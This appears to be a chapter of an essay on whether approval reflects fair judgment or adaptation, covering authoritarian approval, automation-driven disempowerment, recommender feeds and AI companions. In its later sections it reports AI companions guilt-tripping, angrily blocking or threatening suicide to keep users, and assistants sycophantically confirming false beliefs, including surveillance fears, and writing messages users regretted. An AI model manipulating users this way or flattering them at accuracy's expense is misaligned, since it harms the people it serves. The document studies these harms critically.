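Approval does fall when results worsen. The Chinese ratings for corruption fell between 2009 and 2011. In Russia, Putin's directly measured support fell from 88 per cent in March 2015 to 63 per cent in November 2020. The state became more repressive during those years, so his approval should have held steady or risen if fear had been its main source. But his support was back at 84 per cent in June 2022, four months after he invaded Ukraine. Evidently, a war that rallies people behind their leader can raise approval without making them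 richer.

Very few studies can show whether approval recovers while results stay bad, because most interview different people each time and many things change between rounds. The best evidence comes from a survey about air pollution that the Ash Center ran in June 2016. Cunningham and colleagues matched people's answers with that day's official air quality reading for their city. People judged the air fairly accurately, but their satisfaction with life depended more on whether the air was better or worse than usual for that city than on how dirty it was.

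If one city's pollution index averages 150 and another's averages 50, people in the first city would say on an ordinary day that their air is bad, but the pollution would take little away from their satisfaction with life. They would feel worse at 200, and people in the second city would feel worse at 100, though that would be a good day in the first. In the terms used for Ruth, their contentment has adapted but their judgment of the air hasn't. Their approval seems to follow their judgment, because people who thought the air was worse also rated the government lower on protecting the environment. This means that someone can get used to a bad situation and still hold the government responsible for it.

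In the same survey, only 22 per cent thought their local air had improved over the previous five years, but 43 per cent expected it to improve over the next five, so some people's optimism had no obvious basis in experience. Approval based on such optimism could last for a while without results, but presumably not for ever.

Evidence is mixed on whether learning about alternatives lowers approval. Uncensored news made the students in Chen and Yang's study less satisfied with their government, but West German television, which showed East Germans a richer country, seems to have made them slightly more supportive of their own government. Knowing that others live better may not affect approval much if people can't see how to get the same thing at home.

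The apparent lack of majority support for unlimited presidential terms is more revealing, because Chinese people didn't need foreign news to imagine the alternative. Their constitution had limited presidents to two terms since 1982. Using list experiments, Nicholson and Huang found that a clear majority trusted the central government, but they found no evidence that a majority supported removing the limit. Their estimate is too imprecise to show that most people opposed the change, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had adapted so thoroughly that they would approve of whatever their leaders did.

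So fair judgment fits the evidence on why approval rose in China between 2003 and 2016 better than either rival explanation, though fear inflated the level of approval. But people were mainly judging whether their government had improved. A villager who first got medical insurance in 2008 had good reason to be more satisfied, and her satisfaction didn't require adaptation. But it doesn't show that she had compared one-party rule with other systems and preferred it. She could judge her township's clinics very well without ever having considered whether she should be able to vote out the people who ran them. One answer can therefore reflect both fair judgment and adaptation, if she judges the results fairly but against a standard that her situation has narrowed.

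### Rulers who need little from their subjects

China's government needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, but the monarchies of the Persian Gulf need much less from their citizens. Oil and gas pay for most of what the state does, foreigners do most of the work in the private sector, and citizens pay little or no income tax. Desai and colleagues note that oil money has given rulers in the Middle East considerable freedom from pressure to liberalise, and that oil-rich regimes tend to survive even after accounting for how repressive they are.

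Gulf citizens get free schooling and healthcare, subsidised energy, and often a government job, even though their rulers don't need them. One explanation, from the model of the authoritarian bargain, is that citizens can still cause trouble. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced more than $100 billion in new spending on jobs, housing and benefits. Saudi citizens hadn't become more productive, but an uprising had become easier to imagine and more expensive to prevent. That same year, Bahrain's monarchy put down mass protests with the help of Saudi troops, so a ruler may also respond by making sure that an uprising fails.

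Foreign workers in the Gulf are in the opposite position. The economy depends on them, but they get far less from the state than citizens do, partly because an employer can send home anyone who makes trouble. Being useful is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a good share of the wealth. People's share seems to depend more on what they can do to a ruler who ignores them and on whether he regards them as his own people.

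A Gulf citizen's approval is hard to interpret for the same reasons as Ruth's. If he is grateful for his house and salary, he is responding to real benefits. But the money came from oil and gas, and he can't easily tell how much more a different government would have passed on to him. A government that builds up an economy can at least claim some credit for the wealth it distributes, although its people did most of the work.

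### A government funded by machines

Suppose AI systems and robots come to do nearly all the work in Ruth's country, and her government, or the company it controls, owns them. The government pays her an income but no longer needs her labour, taxes or military service.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, and that people could lose their influence as AI gradually replaces workers. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI capabilities and without hostile AI systems. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument the same year, which they called the intelligence curse. They expect AI to leave its owners with little reason to invest in people, as oil can do to a state.

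Automation could change two quantities in the model of the bargain at once, the output per head and the chance p that an uprising succeeds. Take the citizen who was owed 7 units when there were 10 per head and an uprising had an even chance. If machines raise the total to 100 units per head, an uprising is worth 104p to her, so she is owed 52 units if the chance is still even. But if the government also has automated police and soldiers who never change sides, p may fall to 1 per cent, and then she is owed about 1 unit in an economy ten times as rich. She does better than before only if p stays above roughly 7 per cent. The model also leaves out strikes, which would be useless against a government that has no human workers.

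Some evidence contradicts the gloomier prediction. Desai and colleagues used military spending as a measure of a state's capacity to put down a rebellion. They expected governments that were harder to overthrow to provide less of everything, but found that states with higher military spending allowed fewer political rights while spending more on welfare. Governments facing greater instability also spent less on welfare. So a secure government may keep paying people well while giving them no say, which is roughly Ruth's situation. But all of these governments still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a government that needed nobody would act.

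Whether people have political rights before the money arrives may also matter. In the more democratic countries that Desai and colleagues examined, non-tax revenue had no significant relationship with political rights. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Most rich countries support pensioners who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that voting may weaken too as AI takes over more of the work of government and shapes more of what voters believe. That worry is reasonable, but their argument would then depend on elections declining as well as on people losing their jobs.

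*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. There is good reason to question this assumption, because a gradual loss would give people more time to resist than a sudden one. People who were losing their jobs and influence would have years to notice, and they might vote for restrictions, tax the owners of the machines or refuse to allow new data centres. Their resistance would affect how fast AI developed.

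But the scenario could still happen if people felt no wish to resist. Someone who loses her job and her income together has an obvious grievance. If she keeps her income and her life is pleasant, she may adjust to each small loss of influence before the next one comes. Adaptation therefore matters to the debate about gradual disempowerment, because contented people might not interrupt the process as critics expect.

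*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes a version of Galbraith's circle in which an AI system that recommends, persuades and personalises becomes very good at satisfying wants it helped to create or narrow. Ruan treats highly automated economies as a scenario, not a forecast, and finds that economists' predictions about them vary enormously with their assumptions. But even modest automation could create this problem, because the system needs only enough influence over what people want.

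In Ruth's case, the government would also control much of what she needs to judge its performance. Suppose that output per head grows tenfold over fifteen years and her income grows by 20 per cent. She may sincerely and accurately say that the government has made her better off than she was, but it has done very badly compared with what it could have paid her. A Chinese villager could see whether a clinic had opened, and a resident of a smoggy city could see whether the air had cleared. Ruth can't see the output of an automated economy, and if she asks what share of it she gets, the answer will probably come from her companion or her feed.

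## Does using a recommender feed show that people endorse it?

Ruth's provider can judge whether she likes her feed without asking her. It has a record of what she watched every night and for how long, and it can point out that nobody makes her open the app. Many designers of recommender systems reason similarly. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) describe the dominant account in the research literature, which holds that these systems estimate what users prefer and benefit them by satisfying those preferences. They argue that the field has no coherent view of how choice, preference and welfare are related. The field usually assumes something like the economic theory that Nussbaum rejected, in which preferences are nothing more than what people's choices reveal.

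### How a feed is built

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes four stages in building a feed. Software first removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. It then cuts what remains, which may be millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. Next it scores each item by how engaging she is likely to find it. Finally it adjusts the order, for instance so that one person's posts don't fill the screen.

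The scores come from predictions about what the user will do, which rest mainly on how similar users behaved when they saw similar posts. Brown gives a simplified formula, in which P stands for a probability:

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Suppose the software is choosing between a report on Ruth's town council and a video of two neighbours quarrelling over a hedge, and measures viewing time in minutes. For the report, it predicts a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 2 per cent chance of a comment, a 1 per cent chance of a share and half a minute of viewing. The report scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2 = 2.26. For the video, it predicts a 5 per cent chance of a like, a 10 per cent chance of a comment, a 3 per cent chance of a share and a full minute of viewing. Even after a deduction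 for a 10 per cent chance that it is clickbait, the video scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 4 − 1 = 3.65, so Ruth sees it first.

When a user watches a recommended video, the platform records the view. Engineers then retrain the software on the new records, so tomorrow's predictions depend partly on what the feed showed her today. If she never sees a council report, she can't do anything that would raise its score. Platforms also test different rankings on different groups of users and tend to keep the rankings that bring people back.

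### Two ways for satisfaction to rise

Suppose the provider also asks Ruth to rate what she watches out of 10. These invented figures show two ways her average rating could rise.

| | Her rating of engineering documentaries | Her rating of cooking clips | What the feed shows | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 5 | Half of each | 6.5 |
| The feed has come to fit her | 8 | 5 | Only documentaries | 8 |
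| She has come to fit the feed | 4 | 8 | Only cooking clips | 8 |

The provider sees her average rise from 6.5 to 8 in both cases. But the feed of cooking clips would score only 5 by her original ratings. The second outcome may suit the provider better, because good documentaries are expensive and scarce, while cooking clips are plentiful and it is easy to predict which ones people will finish. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to ask Ruth about things the feed no longer shows her and compare her answers with her original ratings.

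Even then, a change in her ratings wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong, because she may have learned to cook and found that she loves it.

Before 2025, researchers often studied the second outcome with computer simulations of both the feed and its users. These simulations showed that a feed designed to get clicks could get some of them by changing what its users wanted. They couldn't show how often this happens with real users, because the researchers had chosen how easily the simulated users' preferences would change.

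### What people watch and what they say they want

Brown imagines skipping one video and then letting another play for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whatever the reason. He might like such videos and want more, or he might think they are a waste of time but have found this one eye-catching. He might also have watched it because he hated it, or not watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him.

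In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each user's algorithmic feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked, for each post, whether the user wanted to see posts like it.

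Users rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. These political posts were much angrier than those in the chronological set. Twitter's own trials had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, the ranking that increased use also gave people less of what they said they wanted.

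Another experiment makes it harder to believe that people's clicks reveal what they want while their survey answers only reflect what sounds respectable. As Brown reports, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Nobody paid them to do so, yet 78 per cent set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Elster would call this precommitment, and it is better evidence than a survey answer because the participants gave up something they would have enjoyed at the time. The experiment cut screen time by only 16 per cent, or 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants still spent nearly two hours a day on their phones, so most of them seem to have wanted to cut back rather than stop altogether.

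Ranking posts by what people say they want can also filter out opposing views. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's twenty or so posts by the user's own answers, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because posts from the other political side had disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A larger pool of posts might have let the ranking include civil ones from opponents. Still, a government whose supporters dislike criticism of it could reduce the criticism they see by building a feed that honestly follows their stated preferences.

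### Paying people to leave

Economists often measure how much people value a free service by asking what they would need to be paid to give it up. But someone who has used the service for years without a break may not know what giving it up would be like. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone, and more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being.

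Afterwards they put a lower value on Facebook than they otherwise would have, and they were still using it less long after they were free to return. Perhaps they had learned that life without Facebook was better than they expected, in which case their earlier valuation was partly a mistake. Or they may have got used to being without it. Either way, some of the value they had put on Facebook depended on their continuing to use it. This doesn't show that they had never endorsed it, since people can value something less and still be glad to have it.

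These people left while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, wanted to know what users would choose if everybody could leave together. In the summer of 2023 they made American college students three kinds of offer, each for four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. A computer generated a payment, and only a student whose price was below it could take part and receive it, so a student who exaggerated might miss a deal she would have liked. The average answers were:

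| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| To leave after the other participating students have been asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| For all participating students to leave, including herself | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave.

A student can consistently demand $55 to give up TikTok and also be willing to pay to abolish it. Suppose a world without TikTok is worth $0 to her, one where everyone including her uses it is worth −$24, and one where everyone but her uses it is worth −$79. Using TikTok makes her $55 better off than being the only one left out, but she would be another $24 better off if it didn't exist. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without their platform why they stayed on it,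 the most common reason was fear of missing out.

A person may use a platform she would vote to close even if her preferences haven't adapted and she has self-control. Like the women Baber describes, she is choosing sensibly from bad options, but hers are bad because other users make the same choice. A government could run a platform that every citizen used every day and most would vote to close.

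When the researchers made the same offers about map apps, students still wanted a substantial payment for everyone to lose them, so they weren't simply expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies. A more serious problem is that only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to join the study, and those who refused may well have liked the apps more. Even so, 39 per cent of those who refused the Instagram study said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The exact averages are therefore unreliable, but it seems safe to say that many regular users would prefer that the product didn't exist.

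How far this applies to Ruth depends on why she watches. She may be in the same trap if the whole town talks about last night's videos, but not if she watches alone and nobody mentions them.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

By 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one or the other for about seven weeks that summer and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The experiment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. Afterwards, these were the shares with two of the opinions it asked about:

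| Feed before and during the experiment | Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic throughout | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative opinions by five to eight percentage points on these two questions, while switching it off made no significant difference. People whose algorithm was switched on also used X more but reported no greater well-being, so the provider can't cite their extra use as a sign that they were more content.

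Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations, than the chronological feed did. By the end of the study, 11.7 per cent of people who had just gained the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users keep seeing posts from accounts they follow when the algorithm is off. The chronological feeds of people who had been given the algorithm contained about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

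If this is right, removing the system doesn't restore people's earlier opinions. It leaves them following accounts they can truthfully say they chose. The result of a process test like Colburn's would depend on whether they could accept the algorithm's part in that choice and still want to follow those accounts.

Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effects persist by comparing two groups of people who started with different feeds. Users of the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they accept that the groups may have differed in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. So the lack of change among people who lost the algorithm could mean that it had changed them permanently, or that it had never changed them much. The first reading fits the evidence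 about followed accounts better, but the study didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, which would have been far more convincing.

### The case for the feeds

The measured effects of feeds on opinion are small, which counts against the fear that feeds can make people approve of a ruler. The shift on X was 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions about policy and current events. Democrats' views hardly moved, and there was no detectable change in party loyalty. Gauthier and colleagues recount that researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine have found little evidence that either shuts people inside political bubbles.

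The results from Meta's platforms are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers there only switched the algorithm off. The experiment on X would also have found nothing if it had done only that. One of the YouTube studies relied on bots, which can record what a system recommends but have no preferences for it to change. Small average effects can also depend on what a platform promotes. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues reported that moving posts with partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds on X changed how they felt about the opposing party. X's own ranking had no such effect in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. A provider trying to change a particular attitude might have more influence on it than one that only wanted people to keep watching. Still, this evidence doesn't come close to showing that a feed could produce most of a government's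 support.

Feeds also do people good. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that filtering out irrelevant options may make it easier for people with limited time to choose in line with their own goals. They also ask whether recommendations are more sinister than word of mouth. Hayek's reply to Galbraith applies here too, since people have always learned their tastes from one another.

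A feed can even undo adaptation. Brown mentions Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Ruth's niece, who never thought of becoming an engineer, might come across a video by a woman who builds bridges. The video could do for her what the educational videos of the Self-Employed Women's Association did for poor women in India. A feed that showed her only what girls in her town already watched could do the opposite.

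Brown also warns that people may draw the wrong conclusions about themselves from their feeds. He imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing videos meant for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts avoiding her conservative relatives, but she may be getting the videos because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims. Because she has no way to find out, Brown wants feeds that users can control and that come with explanations of their recommendations. Ruth would need the same explanations to judge whether her feed had helped her discover cooking or had merely stopped showing her anything else.

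### What taking the feed away can establish

Removing a feed for a month is a good test of what currently sustains a preference. If Ruth stopped caring about the feed within a few weeks, while similar people who kept theirs cared as much as before, her attachment would have depended on continued exposure. The fall in how much people valued Facebook after going without it is a modest example.

Going a month without the feed is a poor test of how a preference began. If Ruth still had no interest in the council afterwards, the feed might have had nothing to do with it, or it might have ended her interest years ago in a way that a month can't reverse. So a provider that switched off its feed and found that nobody's opinions had changed couldn't conclude that the feed hadn't shaped them.

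Taking the feed away from one person also leaves the people around her living as before. Her neighbours still spend their evenings watching their feeds, and the friends she used to call may have stopped expecting to hear from her. If she is miserable and asks for the feed back, it may be because she has few alternatives left. She may also want it more because it was taken away, an effect called reactance.

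A better experiment would begin with people who had never had the feed. Suppose that 40% of them take an interest in their council. Researchers give the feed to a random half, and a year later interest has fallen to 25% in that half but is still 40% in the other. They then remove the feed from some of the people who had it. If interest among them returns to 40%, the feed was suppressing it only while they watched. If it stays at 25%, the feed has changed them in a way that removing it doesn't undo. The researchers could also ask what people would pay to keep the feed, and what they would pay for the whole town to lose it. It is too late to run this experiment on Ruth, who has had her feed for years, and the provider owns the only detailed record of what she used to watch.

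## What do AI companions and assistants do to people's aspirations and judgment?

Ruth's feed only selects what she sees, but her AI companion replies to her. It can comfort her when a friend lets her down, take her side in a quarrel, or tell her she was right to stay at home. This may change what she hopes for from other people and how well she judges them.

For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot in early adulthood. Most of them also shared excerpts from their chat histories. Some developed higher standards for human partners. One woman's former boyfriend had never listened to her, and after dating a chatbot she wanted someone who would. Others lost interest in human partners. One woman, who now took her troubles to her chatbot first, said she was less keen to talk to her boyfriend, though she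 didn't think this was a big problem.

Another participant, a 20-year-old student, had never been in a relationship. She said her companion had taught her what it was like to love someone, and that probably nobody in her life came close to him. She thought that if she married, she could accept whatever her family arranged, "even if it is a marriage without love", because she had already had an ideal relationship. Her only condition was that the marriage shouldn't hurt her or harm her interests.

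### How a companion can raise standards or lower them

The student's remark looks like substitution. She still values love highly and thinks she has had it, so she no longer needs it from a husband, whereas the fox might decide that love is overrated. But she may also be resigned. If she had always expected her family to choose her husband, the companion may only have made that prospect easier to bear, much as West German television seems to have done for life in East Germany. To find out, one would need to know what she hoped for from marriage before she had the companion.

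Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, interviewed 15 women and one man who used the AI boyfriend on Soul, a Chinese social app. One of the young women, also a student, said she might rather not date at all if she couldn't find someone like him, whereas the student discussed earlier would accept less than she might once have wanted.

The same mechanism could explain both. Suppose a woman scores being single at 3, life with a possessive boyfriend at 4 and life with a kind but ordinary one at 6. If a companion raises her score for being single to 5, she will turn down the possessive boyfriend and still welcome the kind one. If it raises that score to 7, she will turn down both. Suppose also that she could keep the companion after marrying, and that it raises her score for a loveless marriage from 2 to 6. She then has little reason to hold out for a loving one. In all these cases, her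 opinion of the two men stays the same and only what she would have without them changes.

Having a better alternative to a relationship is often good for people. In Sen's account of household bargaining, a woman with her own wage can demand more because she has less to lose by leaving. An AI companion might similarly help someone leave a man who treats her badly.

But AI companions also seem to have changed how some participants saw other people. One man admitted that he now wanted a partner to be "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. Another treated his chatbot as a perfect model that made human faults easier to notice. A woman who had grown used to constant validation found it harder to comfort anyone else. If the kind boyfriend's score falls from 6 to 4 because his girlfriend has lost patience with his bad moods, removing her AI companion won't restore what she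 had.

These interviews can't show how common these effects are. Chen and Hiniker found participants through online communities and by contacting people who had written publicly about their relationships, and all participants had to be willing to discuss them. They also described changes from memory, and there was no similar group of non-users for comparison. Many had turned to a chatbot because they were already lonely or unhappy with the people around them, so their low interest in human partners may have come first. The student was talking about a hypothetical marriage. Her remark shows that such substitution is possible, and even a rare effect could matter. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which about 15 per cent of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot as a simulated romantic partner.

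### What users gained

Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall. One woman called hers a trial run. Her companion kept telling her she was funnier and cleverer than she thought, and at college she approached people she would otherwise have felt too awkward to talk to. She said she made many good friends as a result. Her aspirations for human company rose, and the companion seems to have helped her fulfil them.

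Others got help with specific problems. A woman with depression took her medication more regularly because her companion reminded her. An autistic man used his to calm down between therapy sessions. One of Lai and Cheon's participants, whose mother had died by suicide, could talk to her AI boyfriend about her grief when the people around her could no longer listen. Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants gave up their companions when their exams were over or their heartbreak had passed, so they don't seem to have adapted to a life without people. The case of a man who stopped taking medication and left therapy is harder to judge. He says he is much less anxious, but there is no clinician's opinion to compare with his.

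Chen and Hiniker also cite research by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness. A companion could do this either by helping someone make friends or by making her stop missing them, so the reduction doesn't show whether substitution has occurred. To tell which happened, researchers would have to measure what she did and hoped for as well as how she felt.

A randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues (2026) comes closer, because it looked at companion use and people's real romantic relationships. According to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), the trial found that, for some groups, investing in a relationship with a companion takes time and energy away from other people. This is better evidence of displacement than the interviews, because random assignment rules out the possibility that companion users were already less interested in others. But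 the finding applies only to some groups, and people can spend less time on a relationship without wanting it any less.

### Companions that resist being left

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes how the companions behaved. It evidently draws on the same 16 people, so it isn't a second sample. When one student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When a woman said goodbye before deleting the app, her companion's reply made her doubt her decision. Another woman's companion would angrily block her after an argument. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. In the worst case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave.

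Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after relationships. The interviews can't show that the companies intended all of this. Another user, for example, had based the companion that threatened suicide on a possessive character from a book. But a company can profit from a jealous companion without planning one, and it may end up with one if it keeps whichever version holds users longest.

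Elster's condition that a person should know she is free to do otherwise doesn't cover this well. If Ruth's companion sulked whenever she rang a friend, she would still know she was free to ring, but she would find it harder. Of the seven participants who broke up with a companion, five went back. One compared being without hers to drug withdrawal, and another said he hated lying to his friends about his companions but couldn't stop. These people want something they don't fully approve of wanting, so their use of it is poor evidence that they endorse it. The woman who later called her relationship a trial run had used a small form of precommitment, putting her phone in a drawer so that she could study.

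Knowing how an AI companion works may not weaken its influence. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about companions that seemed to be by teenagers. Some described comfort and practice for real relationships, and others described dependence, trouble at school and companions taking the place of people. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, obligation or grief. For example, a teenager can know that a program wrote the plea to stay and still feel guilty about leaving. Colburn's test may miss this kind of influence, because it looks for influences that work only while the person is unaware of them.

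The posts can't show how common dependence is among teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for language about attachment, distress and overuse, so they would have missed many teenagers who use companions without trouble. They also relied on software to guess who was a teenager, and couldn't verify anyone's age.

### Attachment to a companion and approval of its provider

Ruth may love her companion without feeling grateful to the government that supplies it. When updates or safety rules changed the companions of Chen and Hiniker's participants, most of them blamed the company or the regulators and went on loving the companion. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 43 people with AI companions and interviews with 13. Participants felt that companies' changes disrupted their relationships more than the opinions of friends or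 the public did. So each change the provider makes to Ruth's companion risks making her resent the government.

She might also keep quiet because she is afraid of losing it. She would then be like the citizen in the authoritarian bargain, whose silence doesn't mean she approves of the ruler.

How much Ruth has to lose depends partly on whether another chatbot could replace her companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, the users had begun to see it more as they saw their own companions. People may therefore carry over much of what they see in one chatbot to the next. This doesn't show that they would be as attached to the new one, but it suggests that a provider with competitors has a weaker hold on its users than their individual grief implies. Ruth's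 provider may have no competitors, in which case this wouldn't apply to her.

Several of the women using Soul's AI boyfriend disliked that he called them pet names almost immediately, because they thought closeness should develop slowly. He also forgot things, and one woman was shocked when he addressed her by a stranger's name. Some lowered their expectations of him, and one joked that he had the memory of a goldfish. Lowering their expectations was a minor case of adapting to what was available, though here the companion itself had disappointed them.

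The Chinese state also limited what the women could say to the AI boyfriend. Soul has to enforce rules on sexual content, and when Lai made a crude joke to him as part of the research, the system withdrew her message. Participants avoided political and sexual topics or used euphemisms. The interviews don't suggest that they came to agree with the limits, but someone who learns not to raise politics with her closest confidant may eventually think about it less.

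### Validation and judgment

A companion can also help someone rationalize giving up, which Elster's fox did alone when he decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion, which seemed to know her well, that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that "backing away when things get difficult isn't weakness", and that each time she retreated she was cleverly protecting herself from getting hurt. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgment more often.

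An AI system is sycophantic when it flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. In experiments that Chen and Hiniker cite, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right in a conflict, and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. This change in judgment could then change what someone wants. If Ruth became convinced that every quarrel was her friends' fault, she would have less reason to miss them.

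Agreeing with someone isn't always wrong, though. A woman whose boyfriend bullies her may need to hear that she is being treated badly. But a sycophantic companion would say so whether or not it was true. Another participant said she couldn't tell whether her companion had given her the right answer or just the one she wanted to hear, but that it had helped her a lot with her worries.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

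*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often AI assistants might distort people's judgment. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

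Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrub. It might press her into ranking economic needs above nature, although that isn't what she really values. Or it might misstate her view in a public comment she asked it to write. Merely changing her behaviour wouldn't count, nor would the loss of an unimportant skill.

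Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could have this effect, because researchers can rarely see a person's real values in a transcript. They rated the potential as mild, moderate or severe. Where it was moderate or severe, they also looked for signs that the distortion had happened.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
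|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low overall but vary by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. The exact figures are uncertain because another version of Claude did the rating. In a check, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rating within one level could still mistake moderate potential for severe.

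When the assistant risked distorting people's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing anything. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and developed the belief further. In some conversations, a person suspected that someone was watching her, the assistant agreed, and she began to suspect relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies as well.

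People's reactions afterwards depended on what had been distorted. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant wrote, and told it they had immediately regretted doing so. A typical phrase was "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it, even though some had lost money or ended relationships.

Part of this contrast comes from how Sharma and colleagues looked for distortion. They treated regret as a sign that an action hadn't fitted someone's values, so naturally the cases they found often contain regret. For false beliefs, they could also look for actions based on something untrue, even if the person hadn't noticed her mistake. The finding that people can act on a false belief without regret is therefore more informative.

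This also explains why finding no distorted value judgments is weak evidence that there were none. Sharma and colleagues could detect them only if a user recognised the harm in the same conversation. Someone who realised a week later might never tell the assistant. And if the assistant had changed her standards as well as her judgment, she would judge the result by her new standards and see nothing wrong, so their method is least likely to find the people whose values have changed most.

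### What ratings and regret reveal

In thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from Claude users between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got thumbs-up at an above-average rate, whether that potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. In the feed experiments, asking people what they wanted helped to correct what their clicks suggested, but here people's stated ratings favoured the riskier conversations.

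Those ratings weren't necessarily mistaken. A conversation with the potential for harm may do none, and a person who couldn't find the words for a difficult message may have been right to like the one she got. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may simply want to defer to someone else. People may also rate help with their love lives more warmly than help with code, which could explain some of the difference. A thumbs-up shows that the person liked the answer when she got it, before she could know its consequences.

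Developers may still train assistants to produce more of what people rate highly. A common method is to build a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and to reward the assistant for answers the model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. An assistant trained this way could become better at pleasing people while making their judgment worse.

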